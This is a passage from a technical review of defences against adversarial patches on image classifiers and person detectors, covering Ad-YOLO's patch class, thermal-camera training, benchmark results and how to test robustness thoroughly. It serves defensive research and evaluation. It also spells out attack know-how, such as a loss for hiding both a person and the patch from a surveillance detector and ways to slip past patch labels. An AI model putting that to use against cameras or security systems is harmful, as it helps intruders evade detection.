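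The reimplementation may have worked less well than the original for other reasons. On clean Inria photographs it scored 90.0, about six points below the undefended detector, whereas Ji and colleagues' detector lost little more than one point. It wasn't simply badly trained, however, because on clean pictures of computer-rendered people it scored 90.2, compared with 86.4 for the undefended detector.

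The YOLOv10 experiments of Bayer and colleagues are closer to the original in architecture, although they had no patch class. Training on a collection of fixed patches left their detector vulnerable to new ones, and Ad-YOLO would share this weakness unless the patch class made a large difference. The 80.31% is probably too high, but measuring by how much would require a stronger attack on the original model.

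### What the label adds

The missing comparison, with and without the label, exists for infrared cameras. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, trained YOLOv5 to find people in thermal images. Their method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), pastes a random number of unoptimized patches into each training image, with random sizes, angles and positions. Each patch is black, an inverted copy of the image underneath, or random noise. The detector has to find both people and patches, and the classification loss gives people much more weight:

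$$0.9\,L_{person}+0.1\,L_{patch}$$

Strack and colleagues also trained a variant on optimized patches. It resembles Ad-YOLO but places patches at random, because they considered Ad-YOLO's central placement inadequate against attackers who choose where to put the patch. They generated a new patch every 15 epochs, starting at epoch 5, and added it to a growing collection.

The table gives AP50 for people, in percent, averaged over five training runs. AdvPatch is the universal patch of Thys and colleagues. HCB is a design for thermal cameras. An attacker makes it by sticking warming and cooling pastes to clothing. All the patches were digital.

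| Training patches | Patch label | Clean | Random noise | AdvPatch | HCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 92.0 | 64.4 | 20.7 | 36.2 |
| Random | no | 91.9 | 84.1 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Random | yes | 93.6 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| Optimized | no | 92.6 | 87.4 | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| Optimized | yes | 94.0 | 81.6 | 76.4 | 74.3 |

With random training patches, the label raised AP50 under AdvPatch by 28 points. The test set had only 84 images with 154 people, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation between training runs with the same setting was at most about five points. The label also helped against HCB, but less.

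With optimized training patches, the label lowered the scores under all three kinds of patch. The drops were about five points, close to the variation between runs, so the label may have done no harm. It clearly did not help, and the detector trained on optimized patches without the label scored best under every kind of patch.

Strack and colleagues suspect that the labelled detector overfitted to the few patterns it had to locate. The schedule supports this, since 50 epochs allow only three or four optimized patches, compared with 160 in Ad-YOLO's training. The label may also matter mainly when the training patches are harmless. A detector can often ignore a block of random noise unless the label trains it to recognize such blocks. An optimized patch already raises the loss on the person, so the detector has to learn to handle it even without the label.

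The content of the random patches also mattered. AP50 under AdvPatch was 41.1 with only black patches, 78.0 with only inverted patches, and 77.5 with only noise patches. If a detector has only learned to detect black squares, the patch class probably helps little against patches with complicated patterns.

These results look much better than those for random blocks on CIFAR10, where networks trained on the blocks still failed under a full attack. Part of the reason is that thermal attacks can vary little. HCB has nine cells, each hot or cold, so a patch in a given place can have only $2^9=512$ patterns, and random training patches may come close to many of them. AdvPatch has no such limit. Strack and colleagues don't state whether they optimized a new AdvPatch against each trained detector. If they reused one made for the ordinary detector, the 79.0 would be much easier to achieve. The label's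 advantage over the same training without it would remain, but only for that easier test.

POD took no longer to train than an ordinary detector, while the variant with optimized patches took five times as long. Training on labelled random patches is therefore a sensible first defence for thermal cameras. The results on optimized patches are more relevant to ordinary cameras, where an attacker can print any pattern. Those results give no reason to expect that labelling patches will make people easier to find, so the label is useful there mainly as a warning that a patch is present.

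### Hiding both the person and the patch

An attacker who knows about the patch class has to decide whether the warning matters. For someone who only wants to avoid being counted, it may not. For a burglar, a report of a patch at the back door is almost as bad as a report of a person. To hide both, the attacker can lower

$$L_{hide}=\max_i\; o_i\,p_i(\text{person})+\gamma\,\max_i\; o_i\,p_i(\text{patch})$$

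together with the usual terms for printable colours and smoothness. Here $o_i$ is the objectness of box $i$, $p_i$ is its probability for a class, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about the warning. With $\gamma$ at 0, the attack ignores the patch label and puts all its effort into hiding the person.

In YOLOv2, hiding the person and keeping the patch undetected can conflict, because the class probabilities of a box add up to 1. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.8, with probabilities of 0.9 for "person" and 0.05 for "patch", and the attack changes these to 0.2 for "person" and 0.7 for "patch". The person score falls from 0.72 to 0.16, but the patch score rises from 0.04 to 0.56, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports a patch. The attacker can avoid this by shifting the probability to a third class, such as "potted plant", or by lowering the objectness, for example to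 0.2, so that no class on that box can score above 0.2.

Newer YOLO models score each class independently, so lowering one score doesn't necessarily raise another. The attacker still has to find a pattern that disrupts person detection without looking like a training patch. This extra requirement makes the attack harder, but the training doesn't guarantee that no such pattern exists.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested attacks of this kind in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They used Ad-YOLO as a separate patch finder, blanking out the boxes it labelled "patch" and passing the image on to another detector. For the adaptive attack, they added Ad-YOLO's output to the loss, so that the patch had to fool both networks. Of the four defences that find patches by detection or segmentation, including Ad-YOLO, only PAD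 remained largely unaffected, and it relies on a large segmentation model whose gradients are hard to use.

Natural-looking patches can avoid the label even without such an attack. Two of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested make patches that resemble photographs of dogs. For these two attacks, the intersection over union between Ad-YOLO's boxes and the real patches, computed over the pixels of all images together, was 4.6% and 1.8%. It was 18% to 36% for three attacks with abstract patterns.

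However, disguising the patches to avoid the label made them much less effective at hiding people. Without any defence, AP50 for people was 73.5 and 71.2 under the dog patches, compared with 33.9 to 44.4 under the abstract ones.

A patch can also make a detector report a person who isn't there. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests this with images that contain no people, only a patch optimized to make YOLOv2 report one. A higher AP for "person" therefore means a more successful attack. Blanking out the patches that Ad-YOLO found barely lowered this AP for YOLOv2, from 35.4 to 35.1, and slightly raised it for the five other detectors. Two other defences, PAD and NutNet, reduced it to zero on all six.

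The supplement attributes the failure to Ad-YOLO's remaining ability to recognize pedestrians. Ad-YOLO is a YOLOv2 with a "person" class, so a patch that YOLOv2 mistakes for a person can also fool Ad-YOLO into reporting a person instead of a patch. This may be more likely because every patch in its training data was on a person. A separate network whose only class is "patch", such as NAPGuard, cannot label a patch as a person. NAPGuard lowered AP for the false people to about 1 or less on every detector.

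### The patch label on other detectors and newer YOLO models

Ad-YOLO was moderately useful as a patch finder against patches that were not designed to evade it. Averaged over the 11 detectors, it raised AP50 for people from 30.7 to 63.1. Its weakest result was 26.6, on the transformer-based detector DDETR. It ranked fifth among nine defences on average AP50, and NutNet ranked first with 76.5. On clean images, AP50 was 92.69 with Ad-YOLO and 92.70 without it, so false patch reports almost never covered a person.

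These figures measure only the patch label. The person detections in the final output come from the other detector, which wasn't trained on patches, so the results can't confirm or refute the 80.31% that Ji and colleagues reported.

Ad-YOLO did badly on two kinds of patch made for clothing, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch detectors, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, on a larger and more varied set of patches that included neither AdvCloak nor AdvTshirt. SAC marks the individual pixels of a patch, while Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard draw boxes around it. The figures are AP50 for people, in percent.

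| Patch finder | AdvCloak, original | AdvCloak, retrained | AdvTshirt, original | AdvTshirt, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

More varied training patches helped all three, but Ad-YOLO remained far behind the other two. Its older network may be less able to learn so many patterns, or its 20 other classes may compete with the patch class. Testing a version of Ad-YOLO with only the patch class would help separate these explanations. Drawing boxes can't be the reason for the gap, because NAPGuard also draws them.

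*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) presents Ad_YOLO+, a detector built for robots that follow a moving object with a camera. Its main change is a newer network. It adds a patch class to YOLOv5x, the largest of the standard YOLOv5 models. The training images combine COCO with aerial photographs from the VisDrone dataset, with patches pasted over objects that YOLOv5 had found. Each batch is 80% clean and 20% patched.

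In a flight simulator, Ad_YOLO+ reached an AP50 of 71.44% for the tracked objects under attack, compared with 8.76% for an ordinary YOLOv5s. Its AP50 for the patches was 85.35%. The gap between the two detectors overstates the benefit of the patch training because YOLOv5s is much smaller than YOLOv5x, which would have been a fairer baseline.

Gu and colleagues call their attack adaptive because the patch follows the target and changes size with it from frame to frame. Most other papers use "adaptive" for attacks tailored to the defence, which are usually a harder test. Gu and colleagues' stated objective includes an inner maximum, but their published training algorithm only draws images from a ready-made dataset and never attacks the current model. Ad_YOLO+ therefore has the same main weakness as Ad-YOLO, which is that an attacker can look for a pattern outside the dataset.

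A high score for finding patches doesn't mean that people are well protected. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet protected people best despite being only average at locating patches. Covering part of a patch may be enough to break its effect, and a patch may hide too much of the person even when it is located perfectly. Developers should therefore use AP for people under attack to choose between versions of the detector, and use AP for patches only to judge its warnings.

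### What to do when the detector reports a patch

The simplest response to a detected patch is to keep the detector's output and alert an operator. This suits a security camera with a guard on duty, if false alarms are rare. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector wrongly reports a patch in one frame out of 10,000. That makes about 86 false alarms a day. Requiring the report to last for several frames would remove brief errors, but not those caused by a printed T-shirt that stays in view.

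Ji and colleagues measured their 83.91% AP for patches on photographs to which they had added patches, so the figure doesn't show how often the detector falsely reports a patch in ordinary video. Before switching on an alarm, a developer should run the detector on several days of ordinary video from the camera it will use and count the patches it reports.

An automatic system can cover the reported patch and run the detector again. As with PatchCleanser's masks, the detector then only has to recognize a partly hidden person. What covers the patch makes little difference. In the benchmark supplement, black worked somewhat better than grey, and reconstructing the covered area helped only some defences.

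However, covering the patch creates a new risk. If the detector mistakes a real person for a patch, the second run misses someone the first run may have found. An attacker could cause this deliberately with a pattern that triggers the patch label over a large area. When missing a person is the worst outcome, the system should keep every person found in either run.

Keeping the detections from both runs is wrong when the danger is a patch that makes the detector report a person who isn't there, because the false detection from the uncovered image is kept. For a system that counts visitors or unlocks a door when someone approaches, it is safer to act only on people who are still detected after the patch is covered, and to ask for a human check when the two runs give different results.

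When the detector reports a patch, the system can also lower the score required to detect a person nearby. If the usual threshold is 0.5 and a box around the patch has a person score of 0.3, the system could treat it as a possible person. Most boxes with that score are false alarms in an ordinary scene, but a person is more likely to be present near a pattern designed to hide people. A car could respond by slowing down and checking its radar or lidar, which a pattern printed for cameras is unlikely to fool. If the car braked hard at every report, anyone could stop traffic by putting a published patch on a lamp post.

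None of these papers compares such responses in a working system. Whatever the response, the system should still treat an image without a patch report as possibly under attack, since a capable attacker will choose patterns that the detector doesn't label as patches. The system should also save the images behind each report so that the developer can add confirmed patches to the training set. This will only collect patches that the detector recognizes at least some of the time, so the developer still has to find the others by attacking the detector.

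## Testing a patch-trained model with strong enough attacks

A low robust test error can mean that the attack was weak, so a patch-trained model needs more than one test. A sensible starting point is the kind of patch the model trained on, because a model that fails against it needs no harder test. The tester first gives the attack more steps and attempts until the error stops rising, then checks that the results are consistent with each other, and then tries an attack that doesn't use gradients.

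### More steps and more attempts

Rao and colleagues trained one CIFAR10 network on patches at random places and another on patches at one fixed place, with 25 colour steps per patch. They then attacked both with patches at random places, making three attempts per image. The table gives the robust test error in percent for different numbers of attack steps.

| Training patches | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
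|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| Random places | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 |

The network trained on patches in random places misclassified 9.1% of clean images. Attacks of up to 100 steps raised its error rate by only 9 percentage points, but with 1,000 steps, the network misclassified more than half of the images.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then checking that doubling the steps doesn't raise it further. On this network, going from 25 to 50 steps raised the error by only 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000. A tester who stopped there would have reported a 16.8% error. It is safer to start doubling from about 1,000 steps than from the number used in training. Even 1,000 steps were too few here. The error rose by 19.3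 points between 500 and 1,000 steps, so the published figures for this network are probably still too low.

Attacks with invisible perturbations usually level off after far fewer steps than patch attacks. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that going from 40 to 200 PGD steps lowered the accuracy of an $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR10 network only from 52.23% to 52.13%. One likely reason is that each pixel value can move only a short distance. With a bound of 8/255, the allowed range is about 0.063 wide, so an attack with a step size of 0.01 can cross it in seven steps. A patch pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, and the attack also has to put the patch in a harmful place. Step counts from the $L_\infty$ literature are therefore a poor guide to how many steps a patch attack needs.

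Each attempt starts from new random colours and, in this attack, a new random position. At 100 steps, increasing the attempts from 3 to 30 raised the error of the network trained on randomly placed patches from 18.1% to 33.0%. Thirty attempts cover fewer than a tenth of the 336 permitted positions.

Three attempts of 1,000 steps and thirty of 100 steps take the same amount of computation. The long attempts were far more effective against this network, but the short ones were slightly more effective against the network trained on random blocks. Testers can't know in advance which will work better, so they should run both.

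### Scoring each image by its worst result

Let $e_{i,r}$ be 1 if the model gets image $i$ wrong on attempt $r$, and 0 if it gets it right. With $N$ images and $R$ attempts, there are two ways to turn these results into one figure:

$$E_{worst}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_r e_{i,r}\qquad\qquad E_{avg}=\frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i}\sum_{r} e_{i,r}$$

An attacker who has the model can try every patch in advance and use one that works, so the worst case for each image is the right measure. If three attempts on ten images each fool a different three images, the average error is 30%, but the attacker can fool nine of the ten by choosing the attempt that works on each image.

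The average also doesn't show how much repeated attempts help. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success on every image, the average would stay at 5% however many attempts the tester made. But after thirty attempts, the attack would have succeeded at least once on $1-0.95^{30}$, or about 79%, of the images.

Some images must be much easier to attack than others. In the 100-step test, thirty attempts brought the error to 33%, but if all images had been equally vulnerable, the success rate with three attempts implies that it would have reached about 68%. This variation is another reason to record results per image.

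Rao and colleagues score each image by the worst result from 33 attack attempts, three long and thirty short. The network trained with randomly placed patches has an error rate of 60.9% under this measure, compared with 57.2% when only the long attempts are counted. The network therefore misclassified 37 of the 1,000 images only under short attempts.

A weak test can also hide differences between training methods. The next table gives the error in percent under Rao and colleagues' four-direction attack, which also moves the patch.

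| Training | 50 steps, 3 attempts | Full test, 33 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Patches at random places | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| One-direction search | 26.0 | 62.8 |
| Four-direction search | 24.4 | 45.1 |

The three patch-trained networks look equally good in the short test, but in the full test the four-direction network differs from the other two by about 18 points, well beyond the margin of error of roughly 3 points for 1,000 images. The short attack defeated the normally trained network almost completely, so an attack that succeeds against an undefended model may still be too weak to test a defended one.

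Worst-case scoring needs adjusting for universal patches, because the attacker has to choose one pattern for all images. The tester should select the patch that causes the highest model error on a separate set of images, then report the model's error with that patch on the test images. Taking the worst of several universal patches for each image would overstate the threat.

The other adjustment is for models with random behaviour. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a randomized classifier will eventually reject even a clean image if it processes the image often enough. A patch-trained network normally gives the same output each time it processes an image, but if a developer adds a random filter, the tester should pick the strongest patch for each image, then run the model on the patched image many more times and report how often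 it fails.

### Checking that the results fit together

Some results show that the attack isn't working properly. For example, running the attack for more steps should not lower the model's error, at least if the attack starts from the same point and returns the most harmful patch it has found so far.

A larger patch should not help the defender either. An attacker with a 10×10 patch can give its outer pixels the colours already in the image, which leaves an 8×8 patch. On an undefended YOLOv5, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* succeeded on 48.2% of images with patches 80 pixels wide and on 71.1% with patches 160 pixels wide. The rule can fail for a universal patch, which can't copy the pixels of every image, or when a larger patch has fewer permitted positions, as in Rao and colleagues' border region. Without such limits, the tester can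 enlarge the patch until it covers the whole image. The attacker then controls every pixel, so if the classifier still gets some images right, the attack has failed.

A white-box patch should also do at least as much harm as a patch made for another model, because an attacker with the model's weights can use that other patch too. Li and colleagues report figures for this check on their three PBCAT-trained detectors. The table gives AP50 in percent on people, under universal patches.

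| Detector under attack | Patch made for DN-DETR | Patch made for FCOS | Patch made for Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR | 56.3 | 59.9 | 69.2 |
| FCOS | 79.3 | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 83.1 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

Each detector did worst under its own patch, as it should, if the rows of the published table are the detectors under attack. The table's header leaves some doubt about whether the rows or the columns are, but this reading agrees with Li and colleagues' statement that transferred patches did less harm than white-box ones. If the columns were the detectors under attack, Faster R-CNN would score 69.2 under DN-DETR's patch, below the 77.6 under its own, and the attack would fail this check.

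Passing this test doesn't prove that the white-box attack found the best patch. Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 on clean images. A patch made for it lowered that score by 17.8 points, and one made for FCOS lowered it by 14.7, which is a lot for a patch from such a different detector. The detectors may share weaknesses because they had the same kind of training, or the attack on Faster R-CNN may have missed a stronger patch. Starting a new white-box attack from the FCOS patch would be an easy way to look for one.

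When a result fails the check, as Ad-YOLO's did, the tester should repair the attack before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't improve the patch, even though the network may be as vulnerable as it would be without the filter.

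*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. For filters such as rounding, the paper introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar results. For rounding, this can be a function that returns its input unchanged. When a defence behaves randomly, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

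Patch training doesn't add a filter that blocks gradients, so BPDA is usually unnecessary. Li and colleagues attacked their PBCAT detectors without it because the full gradient was available. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial training with PGD does not obfuscate gradients.

A network can learn during training to have gradients that point in the wrong direction. This is a particular risk with short inner attacks, because the network only has to make a few steps fail. The nearly flat error between 10 and 100 steps in Rao and colleagues' test may be a mild case. Following the gradients near the random starting colours did little harm at first, but the attack found many harmful patches when it had more steps.

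Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five signs of gradient masking: a larger perturbation doesn't help the attack, an unlimited one doesn't always succeed, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, a single large step works better than many small ones, and random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.

These signs can reveal a bad test, but a defence can show none of them and still depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a network with added random noise that passes all five checks but remains vulnerable to an attack that averages gradients over the noise.

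### Attacking without gradients

An attack that never uses gradients can reveal masking that PGD would miss. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, developed such an attack for patches, called Patch-RS, which needs only the classifier's output scores. It works by random search:

1. Place a patch at random and fill it with squares of extreme colours, with each colour channel at either 0 or 1.
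2. Make one random change, either moving the patch or recolouring a square inside it.
3. Compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Keep the change if it lowers the margin.
4. Repeat with smaller moves and smaller squares until the margin falls below zero, which means that the classifier is wrong, or until the attack reaches its limit of queries (runs of the classifier).

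On ordinary ImageNet networks, a gradient-based attack still worked better than Patch-RS, which doesn't use gradients. Croce and colleagues used patches of 20×20 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and allowed 10,000 queries. Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of the images with a VGG network and 79.5% with a ResNet, while a white-box version of Rao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98.3% and 82.2%. If Patch-RS succeeds more often than PGD on a patch-trained network, PGD has missed some patches that fool the network.

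Masked gradients are not the only possible reason a white-box attack can do worse than random search. Croce and colleagues also tested attacks that change 24 separate pixels of a CIFAR10 image, on a network adversarially trained against small $L_2$ perturbations. Random search produced an error of 85.7%, and a white-box version of PGD produced 68.7%. They explain that PGD is badly suited to choosing which pixels to change, since each pixel is either in the set or not. Choosing the position of a patch is a similarly discrete problem.

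A tester can tell the two causes apart by running PGD at the position that random search found. If PGD succeeds there, the original PGD attack's position search was too weak. If it still fails where random search succeeded, the cause is probably the gradients.

Recent results suggest that Patch-RS is still useful on newer architectures. *STROKE* (2026) reran it on four ImageNet models, two of them vision transformers, and reports success rates between 82% and 96%. Defences such as PatchGuard lowered the success rate of the paper's own black-box attack and made it need many more queries. A limit of 10,000 queries may therefore be too low for a patch-trained model, and the tester should raise it until the error levels off.

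Metzen and colleagues included a gradient-free attack in their tests of MAT. Rao and colleagues did not use one, so it is unknown whether random search would find patches that their 33 attempts missed.

### What to attack and measure in a detector

A tester has to choose which of a detector's outputs the patch should change. Attacks that hide people usually lower the objectness score or the class score. Thys and colleagues found that lowering objectness worked much better on an ordinary YOLOv2, but the result may differ after patch training, and some detectors have no objectness score. The tester should make separate patches to lower objectness, the class score and their product, wherever the detector has these outputs, and report the lowest AP. An attack on the detector's whole training loss is also useful, but it may cause other errors instead of hiding people.

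Attacks on the box coordinates can do real damage that AP50 doesn't show. If a predicted box has the right size but lies to one side by a fraction $s$ of its width, its intersection over union with the true box is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways, its intersection over union with the true box stays at or above 0.5 until the shift exceeds a third of the box's width. A smaller shift might be dangerous for a robot that has to avoid a person, so its developer should include an attack that shifts boxes and require a larger overlap.

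*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* argues for judging a defence by AP on the attacked objects and the attack success rate, rather than by how accurately it locates patches, as some papers do. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, three of the defences in its benchmark each had an intersection over union of about 21% between the pixels they marked and the real patches. Yet their AP50 for people was 52.4 for SAC, 68.4 for PAD and 72.3 for NutNet, compared with 33.9 without a defence.

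A mask that is too small can have the same overlap (intersection over union) with a patch as one that is too large. Suppose a patch has 100 pixels. A mask of 21 pixels, all inside the patch, has an overlap of 21%, and so does a mask of 476 pixels that covers the whole patch and much of the background. The small mask leaves most of the patch in place, while the large one removes it but may hide part of the person. AP measures how these errors together affect detection, and it also works for patch-trained detectors that never mark patches.

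The attack success rate is usually the share of objects that the detector finds in clean images but misses when a patch is present. It depends on the confidence threshold, which the tester should state. It is worth reporting alongside AP because the two can diverge. In the aerial tests of Wang and colleagues, for instance, AP stayed high while the detector's average confidence in the cars fell far below the usual threshold.

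Averaging over attacks and detectors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the benchmark, PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean AP50 (76.1 and 76.5), but their lowest scores were 41.0 and 55.8. The patches were also made against undefended detectors, so patches designed to defeat both the detector and its defence would probably lower the scores further.

### A minimum report

The table gives an example of a basic report for Rao and colleagues' CIFAR10 network, which was trained on 8×8 patches at random locations. It uses their published results and marks the missing tests.

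| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.1% |
| Random places, 30 attempts of 100 steps | 33.0% |
| Random places, 3 attempts of 1,000 steps | 57.2% |
| Worst of these 33 attempts | 60.9% |
| Worst of 33 attempts with four-direction search | 63.3% |
| 3 attempts of 2,000 steps | missing |
| Patch-RS with at least 10,000 queries | missing |
| Patches made for another patch-trained network | missing |
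| Larger patches, up to the whole image | missing |

The report should also give the number of images, the step size, the permitted positions and the attack's loss. It should list the clean error in the same table, since a model can appear hard to attack further just because it already gets many clean images wrong.

Thorough testing is practical for a network of this size because it needs less than 5% as many attack steps as training. The 33 attempts at random places take 6,000 steps per image, or six million for 1,000 images. Training used 25 steps for each of 25,000 patched images per epoch, or 125 million over 200 epochs.

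For a detector, the report should give clean AP for all the classes it has to find, and AP and the attack success rate under each attack loss. For universal patches, a reasonable minimum would be five patches per loss, each optimized from a different starting point, and the report should give both the lowest and the average AP. For patches optimized separately for each object, Li and colleagues used 200 steps, and a tester should repeat the attack with at least 400 and then 1,000. The report should give patch sizes both in pixels and as a share of the object's box. The tester should also count false detections when patches are placed on empty background.

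## Patches of unseen size, shape and placement

A model adversarially trained on one kind of patch can resist that kind in every test and still fail when an attacker moves the patch, enlarges it, changes its shape or prints the pattern on a whole coat. How much protection remains depends on which of these changes the attacker makes.

### Placement

For each of their two datasets, Rao and colleagues trained one network with every patch three pixels from the top and left edges of the image, while still optimizing the patch's colours for each image. The table compares these networks with ones trained on patches in varying positions. It gives the robust test error in percent when the attacker must use that fixed position, and when the attacker can search for a better one with the four-direction attack.

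| Training patches | CIFAR10, fixed place | CIFAR10, optimized position | GTSRB, fixed place | GTSRB, optimized position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 98.8 |
| One fixed place | 63.4 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 93.9 |
| Random places | 51.0 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| Four-direction search | 27.9 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

On traffic signs, the network trained with patches in one place had an error of 3.0% when the patch stayed there, close to its 2.1% error on clean signs. When the attacker could move the patch, the error rose to 93.9%, hardly better than that of the normally trained network. On CIFAR10, the error rose from 63.4% to 85.1%. This rise was smaller mainly because the CIFAR10 network wasn't very robust to patches in the trained place either.

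Stronger patches did not make up for the locations missing from training. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of colour steps in training from 25 to 50, the error on signs under the four-direction attack fell only from 93.9% to 91.6%. On CIFAR10 it fell to 76.9%, still more than twice the 35.7% error of the network trained with 50 steps at random locations.

The CIFAR10 network trained with patches at random places was more robust even at the fixed place than the network trained only there. With 50 steps, their errors at that place were 13.2% and 45.3% respectively, although only about one in 336 of the first network's training patches was in exactly that position. Perhaps training with the patch always in the same corner produces a narrow response to the patterns that the training attack finds there, while varying the place produces a more general one, but Rao and colleagues did not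 test this. On signs, the two kinds of training gave about equal robustness at the fixed place.

A rise in robustness from 3.0% to 93.9% doesn't necessarily mean that the model also resists patches in places the training left out, such as the central square that Rao and colleagues kept patch-free.

### One patch for many images

Training on image-specific patches should also protect against universal ones. A universal patch $d$ has to raise the average loss over all images $x$, while an image-specific attack can choose the best patch for each image separately:

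$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(x,d)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{d}\,L(x,d)\right]$$

An attacker who picks a patch for each image could always pick the universal patch, so the strongest image-specific patches raise the loss at least as much as any universal patch of the same size in the same places. A model that keeps the loss low under the former therefore also keeps it low under the latter.

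On CIFAR10, a universal patch also left the four-direction network's error close to its clean error, at 9.1%, compared with 74.8% for the normally trained network. These figures are for one target class and one randomly chosen position, which was the same on every image. An attacker could try all ten classes and many positions and keep the most harmful combination, so the worst universal patch probably does somewhat more damage.

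The inequality is useful only if the training attack comes close to the maximum. Metzen and colleagues' baseline, which made a weak new patch for each image, scored only 6% against universal patches.

### Shapes other than rectangles

Wu and colleagues designed DOA, which trains classifiers on optimized rectangles, to protect against objects of other shapes. On faces, they tested it with the adversarial eyeglass frames, which form a thin outline around the eyes instead of a solid block. The frames cover 6.5% of the image, compared with about 10% for the training rectangles. For each image, the attacker tried five starting colours, kept the best and ran up to 300 steps.

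The DOA networks were far more accurate under this attack than the best $L_\infty$-trained network, which fell below 40%, and randomized smoothing, which fell below 20%. Wu and colleagues plot these results without exact figures. They found that training with 70×70 squares or 100×50 rectangles made little difference as long as the training attack used enough steps, so the network didn't need to train on the shape of the glasses.

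The stop-sign attack uses several small rectangular stickers at fixed positions on the sign. The next table gives the percent accuracy of all sixteen versions of DOA after 1,000 attack steps. The columns show the number of PGD steps per training patch.

| Training rectangle and position search | 7 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, full search | 85.0 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
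| 7×7, shortlist | 79.5 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| 10×5, full search | 71.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 10×5, shortlist | 78.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

Even the weakest version did better than randomized smoothing (62.5%) and far better than the undefended network (25%). Training on single rectangles clearly helped against groups of stickers.

Wu and colleagues highlight the 30-step networks trained on 7×7 squares, which scored over 90% with the full search and about 85% with the shortlist. These were the best of eight versions for each search method, and the test set had only 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 points. Most of the scores aren't multiples of 2.5, so they must be averages over several runs on the same signs. With so few signs, a score of 85% has a sampling error of almost 6 points. The average over all eight versions was 81.9% for the full search and 81.1% for the shortlist,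 so this test gives little reason to do the extra computation the full search requires.

For detectors, the evidence on shape comes from tests of defences that find and cover patches. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the benchmark of 13 attacks and 11 detectors, compares square, rectangular, circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped patches. With NutNet, the best defence overall for detecting people, AP50 for people was 64.1 with the rectangular patch and between 81.9 and 83.4 with the other shapes. The rectangular patch was also the hardest for the eight other defences.

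The supplement attributes NAPGuard's worse performance on irregular shapes to its rectangular boxes and its training on only rectangular patches. The reported scores hardly support this, since NAPGuard scored 78.5 on the square patch, 74.1 to 77.4 on the three irregular ones and 52.2 on the rectangle. Each shape also came from a different attack, and the circular patch was meant to make detectors report a person. The differences therefore probably come more from the attacks than from the shapes. A fair test would use one attack and optimize its patch separately for several shapes of equal area.

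### Patches larger than those in training

DOA also gives the clearest results on patch size. Wu and colleagues trained their face networks on rectangles covering about 10% of the image and attacked them with targeted universal patches of up to 25%, at random positions and angles. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Patch size | Undefended | 100×50, full search | 100×50, shortlist | 70×70, full search | 70×70, shortlist |
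|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 81.2 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 92.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 44.1 | 31.3 |

Patches 1.5 times the size of the training rectangles only slightly reduced the accuracy of three of the four networks. At twice the training size, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 92.2%. Wu and colleagues describe DOA as highly robust at this size, but only some versions were. The shortlist gave the best result with squares and the worst with oblong rectangles, so the differences may be largely due to chance. At 25%, all four networks failed on most of the images.

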